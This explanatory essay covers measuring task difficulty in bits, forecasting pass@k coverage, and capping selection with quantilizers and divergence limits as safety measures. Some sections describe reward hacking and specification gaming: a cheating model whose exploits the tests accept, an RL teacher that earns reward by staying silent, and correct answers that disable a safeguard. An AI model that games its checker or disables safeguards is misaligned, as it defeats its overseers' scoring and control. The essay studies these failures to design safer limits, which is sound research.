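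In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These scores are on a corrected version of the benchmark, released after an audit that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4 in September (97.6% before rounding). The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two are public, according to the website systems-analysis.ru, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones.

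The errors probably account for part of the flattening in 2025. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but in a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, it reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. If a third of the problems in GPT-5's runs were impossible to pass, its 46% would be 69% of the rest.

Errors cannot explain all of the later progress, since scores were also rising on the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the 48 private problems in one run and 17% in two. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. The standard GPT-5.4 needed ten runs to reach 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so the Pro version had an advantage of about 3.3 bits on this set.

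A rare success by one model was a good sign that a later model would solve the problem easily. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, but only four of the other 35.

The point where GPT-5's curve levelled off was a poor predictor of later models' results. A problem that GPT-5 failed 132 times needs at least about 5.5 bits from GPT-5, but that minimum doesn't apply to other models. Even if GPT-5 would never have passed 50%, its successors could solve the remaining problems easily and also benefit from the corrected answers.

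### Open problems and the budget per attempt

GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on Tier 4 but did much worse on harder tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. With one attempt per problem and a $300 budget per attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other recent models solved none.

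Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups. These attempts don't count toward its benchmark score. The table includes all attempts at the five problems the model solved, with difficulty estimated from the observed success rate.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Bits, rough estimate | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | under 0.7 | $47 to $271 |
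| 126 | 4 of 4 | under 1.1 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1.0 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1.6 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1.6 | $617 |

The estimates for the last three problems are very uncertain, since one success in three attempts is compatible with anything from 0.1 to 6.9 bits. They also mix several base distributions, because an attempt's budget is one of the sampling settings. Every solution to those three problems cost more than $300, so each successful attempt would have failed under the benchmark's limit. A coverage curve made from $300 attempts might have stayed flat over many attempts on problems that took only a few at a higher budget.

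A total of 172 attempts at the other 63 problems produced no solutions. Most of the problems got only two to five attempts, and a three-bit problem would remain unsolved after five attempts about half the time. But if all 63 needed three bits, the 172 attempts should have produced about 21 solutions. At 95% confidence, no more than about eight of the problems can be that easy.

Some of the difficulty may also come from having to write the proof formally for the checker. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but its translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. If a model finds the right idea in one attempt out of eight and then formalizes it successfully one time in 32, the task needs three bits for the mathematics and five for the formalization. Adding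 the missing result to the library could remove most of those five bits without changing the model.

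## Predicting large-sample results from few attempts

Most of the Erdős problems got only a few attempts because an attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. Even when attempts are cheap, solving a 20-bit task takes about a million on average. Researchers therefore estimate difficulty from smaller samples, either by counting successes on the task itself or by fitting a statistical model to a whole benchmark.

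### Error bars in bits

If a model solves a task s times in n attempts, the estimated difficulty is log2(n/s) bits. When successes are rare, their number varies between batches by about √s, which is a relative error of 1/√s. A small relative change in the success rate p changes −log2 p by 1.44 times as much, so the standard error is about 1.44/√s bits. That is 0.7 bits for four successes, 0.36 for 16 and 0.14 for 100. Each additional bit of difficulty doubles the number of attempts needed for a given precision. Getting four successes takes about 4,000 attempts on a ten-bit task and about four million on a 20-bit task.

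With so few successes, the error is also lopsided. Four successes in 4,096 attempts give an estimate of ten bits, but the exact 95% interval runs from 8.6 to 11.9.

If all n attempts fail, we get only a lower limit on the task's difficulty. At 95% confidence, this is about log2 n − 1.6 bits, or 11.7 bits for 10,000 attempts. The failures are almost no evidence that the task is impossible. Someone who initially thought a task was equally likely to need 20 bits or be impossible would be only 50.2% sure it was impossible after 10,000 failures.

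Many tasks on hard benchmarks have no recorded successes. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that in Brown and colleagues' records, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each. Since these are 62% of the problems, the median problem is among them, and we have only a lower bound on its difficulty. A common statistical convention adds half a success to each count, which would put the 87 problems at 14.3 bits each, but that number comes from the convention rather than the data.

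### Extending the coverage curve as a straight line

The simplest forecast for a whole benchmark extends the measured curve. Under Brown and colleagues' formula, coverage(k) ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b)), the logarithm of −ln(coverage) is linear in the logarithm of k. One estimates coverage at every k up to the number of attempts per task, takes these logarithms, fits a line by least squares and reads off its value at a larger k. For example, if coverage is 30% at ten attempts and 50% at 100, −ln(coverage) falls from 1.20 to 0.69, a factor of 0.576. Each further tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor, so predicted coverage is 67% at 1,000 attempts and 79% at 10,000.

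Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that line fitting violates two assumptions of least squares, that the points are independent and that they are equally precise. The points all come from the same attempts, and for a task with both successes and failures, the estimate at any one k determines the estimates at all the others. Their precision also varies with k. If a task has a 1% success rate and gets 100 attempts, the standard deviation of its estimated coverage is one percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100.

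The fitted line may also be the wrong shape. Some benchmarks have no power-law tail, and on others the tail may appear only when k is larger than the number of attempts sampled.

### Fitting the distribution of success rates

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of success rates across tasks instead of the coverage curve, since the tasks with tiny success rates determine how coverage grows. They divide each task's successes by its attempts and sort the tasks into intervals by this observed rate. The bottom interval holds the tasks with no successes, which can be counted even though their exact success rates are unknown. They then choose the distribution of success rates p that best matches the number of tasks in each interval, and average 1 − (1 − p)^k over it to get coverage at any k.

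The method uses distributions with an adjustable maximum, because on many benchmarks no task has a success rate above 1% or 10%. On artificial data with a known tail exponent, the method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth that of a straight-line fit. The straight-line fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to be as accurate.

Kazdan and colleagues object to how this method estimates the maximum, which is by multiplying the highest observed rate by (n + 1)/n. This correction resembles one for uniform distributions but has no justification for the distributions in question. When they applied the method to tasks whose success rates were spread evenly between zero and one, the fitted distribution had too many hard tasks, which they attribute to the widths of the intervals. Sorting tasks by observed rate could also contribute, because a task with a 2% success rate has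 a 13% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, and the method would then count it among the hardest.

### The beta-binomial fit

Kazdan and colleagues fit the success counts directly, without sorting them into intervals. They assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α means many hard tasks, and α is also the exponent of the power-law tail. The probability of s successes in n attempts is then

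C(n, s) · B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The fit chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. A count of zero needs no special treatment, and tasks can have different numbers of attempts.

In this forecast, after j failed attempts on each remaining task, the next attempt solves a share α/(α + β + j) of those tasks. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the first attempt solves 25% of the tasks, the second solves 17% of the remainder, and the third solves 12.5% of what is then left. About 11% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.1% after 10,000. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the same distribution to forecast coverage for untested models, by letting α and β depend on model size and the amount of training data.

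Kazdan and colleagues also change which tasks get the attempts. They give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. They reason that distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 75% one does little to help predict coverage at large k. For one simple estimator, they prove that the ideal number of attempts on a task is proportional to the square root of p · (1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To forecast coverage at 1,000 attempts, the ideal allocation therefore favors tasks that need about 11 bits, giving each of them about 3,000 times as many attempts as a task with a 1% success rate.

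How much this helps depends on the benchmark. Suppose 99 tasks have success rates between 10% and 30%, one has a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the budget is 10,000 attempts. An even split gives the hard task 100 attempts and a 1% chance of a success. Under Kazdan and colleagues' rule, the other tasks take roughly 550 attempts to solve and the remaining attempts go to the hard task, which raises its chance of a success to about 61%. If most tasks are hard, the rule frees few attempts to reallocate. In their simulations, it helped a lot when a few tasks were much harder than the rest and hardly at all when hard tasks were common. On real benchmarks, they could not clearly separate the rule's effect from that of the beta-binomial fit.

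### How well the forecasts held up

Kazdan and colleagues tested the three methods on existing records of 10,000 attempts per task, including Brown and colleagues' results on MATH and CodeContests. They gave the methods at most 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per task on a set of 128 tasks. They then forecast coverage at up to 10,000 attempts per task, seven doublings beyond 78, and took the true values from the full records. Their paper and Schaeffer and colleagues' also use records of repeated harmful requests.

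The beta-binomial fit predicted coverage most accurately on all the data sets. For some models, the charts show that its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs. Schaeffer and colleagues' method consistently underestimated coverage at large k, as expected if it overstates the number of hard tasks. The straight line was the least accurate and often predicted coverage above 100%.

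That last result may not apply to Brown and colleagues' formula, which can never exceed 100%. Kazdan and colleagues write the regression as a line fitted to the logarithm of coverage, while Brown and colleagues' formula requires taking a second logarithm. With Kazdan and colleagues' version, coverage in the example above would grow by a factor of 5/3 for each tenfold increase in attempts and reach 139% at 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues' objections to least squares apply to both versions, but the size of the errors may differ.

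Singh and Singh checked the beta-binomial model on four sets of records. They fitted it to the expected distribution of success counts for 64 attempts per task, so any error comes from the assumed shape and not from chance. The table gives the share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Its last column gives the range of values consistent with the results of 16 attempts per task, without assuming a particular shape.

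| Model and task set | From observed success rates | Beta-binomial forecast | Range without an assumed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.7% | 8.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.1% | 4.3% | 0.003% to 7.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.001% | 0.21% to 0.48% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 71.3% | 72.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% |

The forecasts use success rates with half a success added to each count. This matters only for CodeContests, where the comparable observed figure is 68.1%.

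For MATH, the forecasts are within about two percentage points of the observed figures. For GSM8K, the coverage forecast is off by only 0.2 points, but the predicted unsolved share is about 200 times too small. Nearly all of the actual unsolved share comes from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts (9.6 bits). Every other problem had a success rate above 20%, and a beta distribution fitted to such a cluster has almost no tail near zero. A forecast can therefore predict coverage almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the hardest task.

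All these records come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models solve nearly every problem in many benchmarks, so their curves may resemble the GSM8K case, where the fit performed worst.

### Why more tasks do not settle the forecast

The ranges in the table are wide because n attempts per task determine the averages of p, p² and so on only up to p^n. The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over the tasks, which depends on these averages up to p^k. With one attempt per task, for example, a benchmark on which every task has a 50% success rate looks the same as one on which half the tasks are always solved and half never are. With two attempts, coverage is 75% on the first benchmark and 50% on the second.

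Singh and Singh prove that a similar pair exists for every n. For 64 attempts, they construct two distributions of difficulty that give identical success counts, although the unsolved share falls as 1/(k + 1) under one and eventually exponentially under the other. Testing more tasks with 64 attempts each cannot distinguish them.

In the MATH records for the 8B model, increasing the attempts per task from 16 to 64 narrows the range from 0.09–16.8% to 6.6–6.8%. The calculation assumes that the frequency of every success count is known exactly, so 64 attempts may not be enough in practice. Singh and Singh also give an interval that is valid for a real benchmark with a limited number of tasks. With 16 attempts per task, this interval typically runs from practically zero to 42%. It uses only the share of tasks with no successes, so a better method could narrow it.

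### Reading the tail from rounds of attempts

Until every task has a success, Kazdan and colleagues' sampling rule is the same as giving each unsolved task one attempt per round, which Meir and colleagues call Reset-and-Discard. Meir and colleagues use it mainly to solve more tasks for the same money. In a simulation with Brown and colleagues' records of 266 SWE-bench Lite issues, Reset-and-Discard took 922 attempts to solve a quarter of the issues, while working on one issue at a time took 16,165.

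The rounds also give an estimate of the tail exponent. If success rates follow a beta distribution, then after n rounds the number of remaining tasks divided by the number solved in the next round is (n + α + β)/α, a straight line in n with slope 1/α. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, the ratio rises from 4 to 6 to 8. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the first 15 rounds gave an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, and the coverage curve at large k also gave 0.34.

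The error is small because it comes from averaging over many reshuffled versions of the same records. A single run would be much noisier. By the time about 20 of the 164 tasks remain, a round solves fewer than one task on average, and the ratio is undefined for any round that solves none.

Meir and colleagues prove that the procedure solves more tasks per attempt than other ways of dividing independent attempts, even with a faulty checker, provided that the checker's false positive and false negative rates sum to less than one. The exponent is more sensitive to checker errors. If the checker accepts 2% of wrong attempts on every task, each round drops at least about 2% of the remaining tasks, so the ratio levels off near 50 or below and the power-law tail disappears from the data.

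### Where extrapolation fails

The share of a benchmark's tasks left unsolved after k attempts can include a slowly shrinking part that only becomes visible at large k. Kazdan and colleagues describe an unsolved share that is the sum of two power-law terms, the larger of which falls faster. For example, if the unsolved share is 0.9/k^0.5 + 0.05/k^0.1, it is 14.5% at 64 attempts, and the slow term accounts for less than a quarter of that. A power law through the values at 16 and 64 attempts predicts that 0.24% of the tasks will remain unsolved after a million attempts. The formula gives 1.3%, nearly all of it from the slow term.

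Impossible tasks have a similar effect. A beta distribution has no separate group of tasks with p = 0, so its forecast always approaches 100% coverage as attempts increase. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark on which half the tasks had a 30% success rate and half were impossible. When attempts were divided evenly among tasks, the beta-binomial fit overestimated coverage at 1,000 attempts and improved only slowly as the total number of attempts grew. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks helped, because a long run of failures at least shows that a task is unlikely to be solved within 1,000 attempts. The model could include a group of impossible tasks, but the estimated size of that group would depend on the shape assumed for the distribution of success rates among the hard tasks.

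All three methods also assume that the success rate on a task stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude systems that reflect on their failures or repair code using error messages, because each attempt then changes the odds of the next. Independent attempts cannot raise coverage by more than 25 percentage points when the number of attempts doubles, so a larger gain would reveal such learning, but slower learning could go unnoticed.

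Even without these problems, the prediction depends on the choice of formula. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts, and its coverage had recently been rising by 4.7 percentage points per doubling of attempts. Continuing at that rate gives 81% at 10,000 attempts. A power-law tail with an exponent of 0.12, which Meir and colleagues estimate for the same model and benchmark, gives 72%. At a million attempts, the power law gives 84%, while the constant rate gives an impossible 112%.

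### Hints for tasks that no attempt solves

If a model never solves a task, giving it part of the solution can make the task easy enough to measure. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of a worked solution, a solution with some words hidden, or help from a stronger model in choosing each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. They fitted one formula to accuracy as a function of model size and help, then used it to predict larger models' accuracy without help. Across several model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a forecast from unaided scores. The main comparison covers only cases in which some models scored zero, where forecasts from unaided scores are weakest.

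These forecasts are for larger models, not for more attempts by the same model. For a single model and task, though, a hint can give an upper limit on the bits needed. Suppose h is the opening of a correct solution. One way for the model to succeed is to write h itself and then finish correctly, so

bits needed ≤ −log2 P(h) − log2 P(success after h).

The model's token probabilities give P(h) without any sampling, and attempts that start from h give an estimate of the probability of success from there. If P(h) is 2^−25 and one attempt in eight succeeds from h, the task needs at most about 28 bits. Combined with 10,000 failed attempts without the hint, this puts the difficulty between 11.7 and 28 bits. It also shows that the task is possible, which the failures alone cannot show. The true difficulty may be far below the upper limit, because other openings can also lead to correct answers.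 The limit holds only if h is the start of the model's own answer, under the same sampling settings. Van Adrichem and colleagues put their written hints in the prompt, which changes the base distribution.

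## Using the estimates to limit how hard a system selects

If developers know roughly how many bits of selection a task needs, they can limit a system to about that much. This is useful because selection can make harmful outputs more likely along with correct ones. The limit has to work even if nobody can say in advance which outputs are harmful.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit of this kind, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarized the idea in a 2015 announcement, *New paper*. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the best action. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

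Picking from the top fraction q of actions multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/q, so expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 (3.3 bits of selection) and 100 times for q = 0.01 (6.6 bits). Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. If each probability can rise by at most a factor of 1/q, the best strategy is to raise the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions by the full factor until they add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

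Sampling until a checker accepts an attempt is quantilization with a pass/fail score, where q is the acceptance rate. Picking from a fixed batch of n attempts also caps how much selection can raise any output's probability, at a factor of n, though it isn't exactly quantilization. Developers can enforce this cap by counting attempts, without knowing the acceptance rate.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with faulty scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, they did better by the true measure than a system trained to maximize the faulty score. Compared with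 imitating all the demonstrations, imitating the top 1% worked much better for a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. A trained network only approximates the distribution it imitates, so the theoretical guarantee may not hold for it.

### A limit for a ten-bit task

Suppose a task needs ten bits and the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The checker accepts exactly the correct answers but does not test for harm. Sampling until the checker accepts an attempt makes each correct output 1,024 times as likely. Even if every harmful output is also a correct answer, the chance that the returned answer is harmful is 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

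In general, if the task needs B bits and harm has a base probability of 2^(−G), the bound is 2^(B − G). Here G is 19.9, which leaves a margin of 9.9 bits. For a 20-bit task with the same base rate of harm, the bound exceeds one, so it provides no guarantee.

We can also start from the highest probability of harm we will tolerate per task, H, and calculate how many bits of selection to allow. If the base probability of harm is h, the limit is log2(H/h) bits. The coverage curve then shows how many tasks a batch of H/h attempts can solve. The table uses h = 1/1,000,000 and two coverage curves from earlier sections: Brown and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, and the hypothetical benchmark with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 20 bits.

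| Tolerated harm per task | Attempts allowed | Bits allowed | Coverage, Llama on MATH | Coverage, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 27% | 7.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6.6 | 82.9% | 37.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 98.4% | 70.5% |

The slope of the curve therefore measures the benefit of accepting more risk. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, each time the tolerated harm doubles, Llama can solve another 2.3% of the MATH problems, compared with 5% on the hypothetical benchmark.

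These coverage figures slightly understate the success rate possible under the cap. On a ten-bit task, a batch of 1,024 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 and a perfect scoring function always succeeds. Larger batches close the gap. With a pass/fail checker, they do not raise the 0.1% bound, because the sampler picks at random among the accepted attempts. If a learned score ranks the attempts instead, the bound grows with the size of the batch.

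### A limit on average divergence

Reinforcement learning of language models usually limits or penalizes divergence from a base model, and this divergence is an average over outputs. If no output can become more than 1,024 times as likely, the divergence is at most ten bits. But a ten-bit limit on divergence still allows some outputs to become far more than 1,024 times as likely.

To make an event with base probability h happen with probability c, a system needs a divergence of at least d(c‖h), the binary divergence. When h is tiny, this is approximately

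c · log2(1/h) − H(c),

where H(c) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability c. For h = 1/1,000,000, log2(1/h) is 19.93, and H(c) is close to one when c is near one half. Setting the divergence to ten bits gives c ≈ 11/19.93, or about 55%.

The harmful outputs are then about 550,000 times as likely as before, and all others are about 0.45 times as likely, but the logarithms of these factors average only ten bits. The probability of harm can therefore reach 55% under a ten-bit cap on average divergence, but only 0.1% under a ten-bit cap on the factor.

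Keeping harm below 0.1% would require a much lower divergence limit, about 0.0085 bits. At that limit, the system could succeed on the ten-bit task at most 0.6% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested divergence limits. They trained a system based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student played by the original model. The teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. They capped the total divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits).

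With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few empty turns, the original model was also likely to continue with empty turns, so staying silent added little divergence. With a ten-nat limit, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those with the ten-nat limit 85% of the time, and to those with the 20-nat limit 89% of the time.

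Longer conversations with the same total limit did not reduce the proportion of empty replies, and with 20 nats they increased it. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring total divergence instead of divergence per token. Capping the factor might not have prevented the empty replies either. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, so either kind of limit would allow a pattern to become certain if its base probability was at least 1 in 22,000. Capping the factor gives more protection only against rarer events.

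### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

A system can also raise its average score with almost no divergence by making very rare, large scoring errors more likely. Suppose the probability that a score overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t³, for t of one or more. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 points from one in a billion to one in a hundred would add at least about ten points to the average score and take 0.22 bits of divergence. Raising the probability of an error above a million points from 10^−18 to 1 in 100,000 would also add at least about ten points, but take only 0.0004 bits.

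Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a score is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, its average can rise without limit while the divergence from the base model approaches zero. This happens when nearly all outputs are ordinary and a few have extremely high scores. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, its average stays close to the base model's.

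A cap on the factor rules out both changes in the example, since they multiply probabilities by ten million and ten trillion. But it does not guarantee that selection improves quality. Kwa and colleagues also analyse selection of outputs that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to the base model's level, because beyond some point additional bits mostly select for larger errors.

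The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have this problem. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found a response so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats (19.3 bits), but doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed higher scores.

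Light-tailed errors do not guarantee improvement either. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as selection increased, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this happened because the scoring errors were related to quality. Their proof that light-tailed errors are harmless assumes the two are independent, which they expect to be false in practice.

### What the checker lets through

Selection can make a harmful output more likely only if the checker accepts that output. If a is the probability that an attempt is both harmful and accepted, and s is the overall acceptance rate, the first accepted attempt is harmful with probability a/s. Adding a filter that rejects 99% of harmful attempts and few others would lower a by a factor of 100, allowing about 6.6 more bits of selection at the same risk.

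A coverage curve measured with a lax checker sets the limit too low for the true task. In the earlier example, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong attempts makes a ten-bit task look like a 6.5-bit task. A developer who allowed 91 attempts on that basis would get a correct answer in the batch only 8.5% of the time, even after switching to an exact checker. A checker that rejects half of the correct attempts makes the same task look like an 11-bit task, so the developer allows a factor twice as large as would be needed with an exact checker.

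Keeping the number of bits low does not protect against harm that is common among the model's attempts and that the checker accepts. In the earlier example, the model cheats successfully in 60 of 100 attempts and solves the task honestly in five. If the tests accept the cheating, selection takes only 0.6 bits, but 92% of the returned answers are cheats.

### Setting the limit from the accuracy of the score

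Developers who do not know the base rate of harm can instead set the limit from how accurate the score is. Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's that applies if true quality is never higher than the score. If the score overrates outputs by k on average under the base distribution, a quantilizer's average quality is at least

average score − k/q.

With b bits of selection, 1/q is 2^b, so each additional bit doubles the possible loss from scoring errors. The guarantee is best at the number of bits where a small increase in selection would raise the average score and the possible loss by the same amount.

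Suppose the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 per bit over the relevant range. If k is 0.001, the guarantee is highest at about 6.2 bits, where the average score is 0.61 and quality is at least 0.54. If k is 0.0001, the best limit is 9.5 bits. In this example, cutting the score's average error to a tenth allows 3.3 more bits, and overestimating that error by a factor of ten sets the limit 3.3 bits too low.

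For a pass/fail checker that accepts every correct answer, k is the probability that an attempt is wrong but accepted. If q is the acceptance rate, the guaranteed quality is the checker's precision.

Estimating k requires reliable labels for a sample of ordinary outputs. If a pass/fail checker makes no false acceptances in a sample of 30,000 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that k is at most 0.0001. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a related method that chooses a selection threshold from base-model samples alone. The method weights each sample by how much more likely selection would make it, estimates the risk after selection, and adds a correction for the limited number of samples.

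The guarantee depends on true quality never exceeding the score. Ordinary actions may have drawbacks and benefits that the score leaves out, and a quantilizer could keep the drawbacks but lose the benefits that offset them. Carey proves that if the part of quality missing from the score can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

### Measuring the base rate of harm

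It takes about three million harmless attempts to show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm per attempt is at most one in a million. That is about 3,000 times the average number of attempts needed to solve a ten-bit task. If only the returned answers matter, people can inspect just the accepted attempts. About 3,000 harmless successes would show, with the same confidence, that the probability of harm in an accepted attempt is at most 0.1%, but getting that many successes on a ten-bit task also takes about three million attempts.

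*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to estimate a lower bound on how many outputs a model will produce for a prompt before the first unsafe one. The method divides a limited sampling budget unevenly among prompts to make the estimates more useful. A developer could use this bound to cap the number of attempts.

The risk also varies between prompts, so a safety limit based on the average could fail on the worst ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated for each prompt the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output. It used the ten highest probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest in a much larger one. For misuse, it mostly measured the probability of one specific text, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling but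 misses other texts that convey the same information.

Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In their misuse tests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A tenfold underestimate of the base rate makes a limit 3.3 bits too high. The study drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are when users change their prompts to get around safeguards.

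### When the base distribution is unsafe

Limiting selection relative to a base distribution does not make that distribution safe. If a model does harm in 1% of attempts, 6.6 bits of selection can make harm certain. Even a model that imitates trustworthy people may sometimes do things they never would. For example, in an unfamiliar situation, it might give a dangerous action a probability of one in 1,000 because its training data do not rule it out. Ten bits of selection would then be enough to make the action certain.

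Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized learner that predicts a person's actions by considering every computable explanation. After an unprecedented event, another system can start pursuing a faulty goal almost optimally while diverging little from the learner's predictions, as long as the event and the goal have short descriptions. More training data helps very slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

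*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious learner that underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, asks the person for help. If it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, any limit on the factor relative to the learner also holds relative to the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues recommend using such a learner as the base distribution but say nobody has a practical way to build one.

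Training can also do some of the selection before sampling starts. If reinforcement learning reduces a task from ten bits to three, a limit based on measurements of the trained model covers only the remaining three bits. The same training may have made harmful outputs more common, so developers need to remeasure the base rate of those outputs after every change to the model.

### Harm tied to success and repeated use

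On some tasks, many of the correct solutions are harmful. Suppose half of the correct attempts at a ten-bit task disable a safeguard. Attempts that do this then make up one in 2,048 under the base distribution but half of the returned answers. The bound still holds, since 1,024/2,048 is one half, but the margin between success and harm is only one bit. This can't be seen from a coverage curve, which includes harmful successes along with the others.

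A small risk per task also adds up over many tasks. If each of 1,000 tasks has an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. To keep the total risk fixed, developers must give up one bit of selection per task each time the number of tasks doubles. In the example with a one-in-a-million base rate, keeping the total risk over 1,000 tasks at about 0.1% leaves no bits for selection on any task.

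The total can be worse if harm comes from a combination of outputs. Ten bits of selection on each of two tasks can make a particular pair of answers about a million times as likely. If two pieces of code are harmless separately but dangerous together, and the model without selection writes that pair once in a million tries, the two limits could still let it write the pair every time. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A single ten-bit limit on the pair would avoid the problem, but it would leave only five bits for each task if they shared it equally.

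These bounds apply to the answer a system returns, but a software agent can also do harm during attempts that the checker later rejects. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm as it runs, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of doing harm at least once, even if the checker recognizes every harmful result. For such agents, the risk grows with the number of attempts, even if the checker applies few bits of selection.
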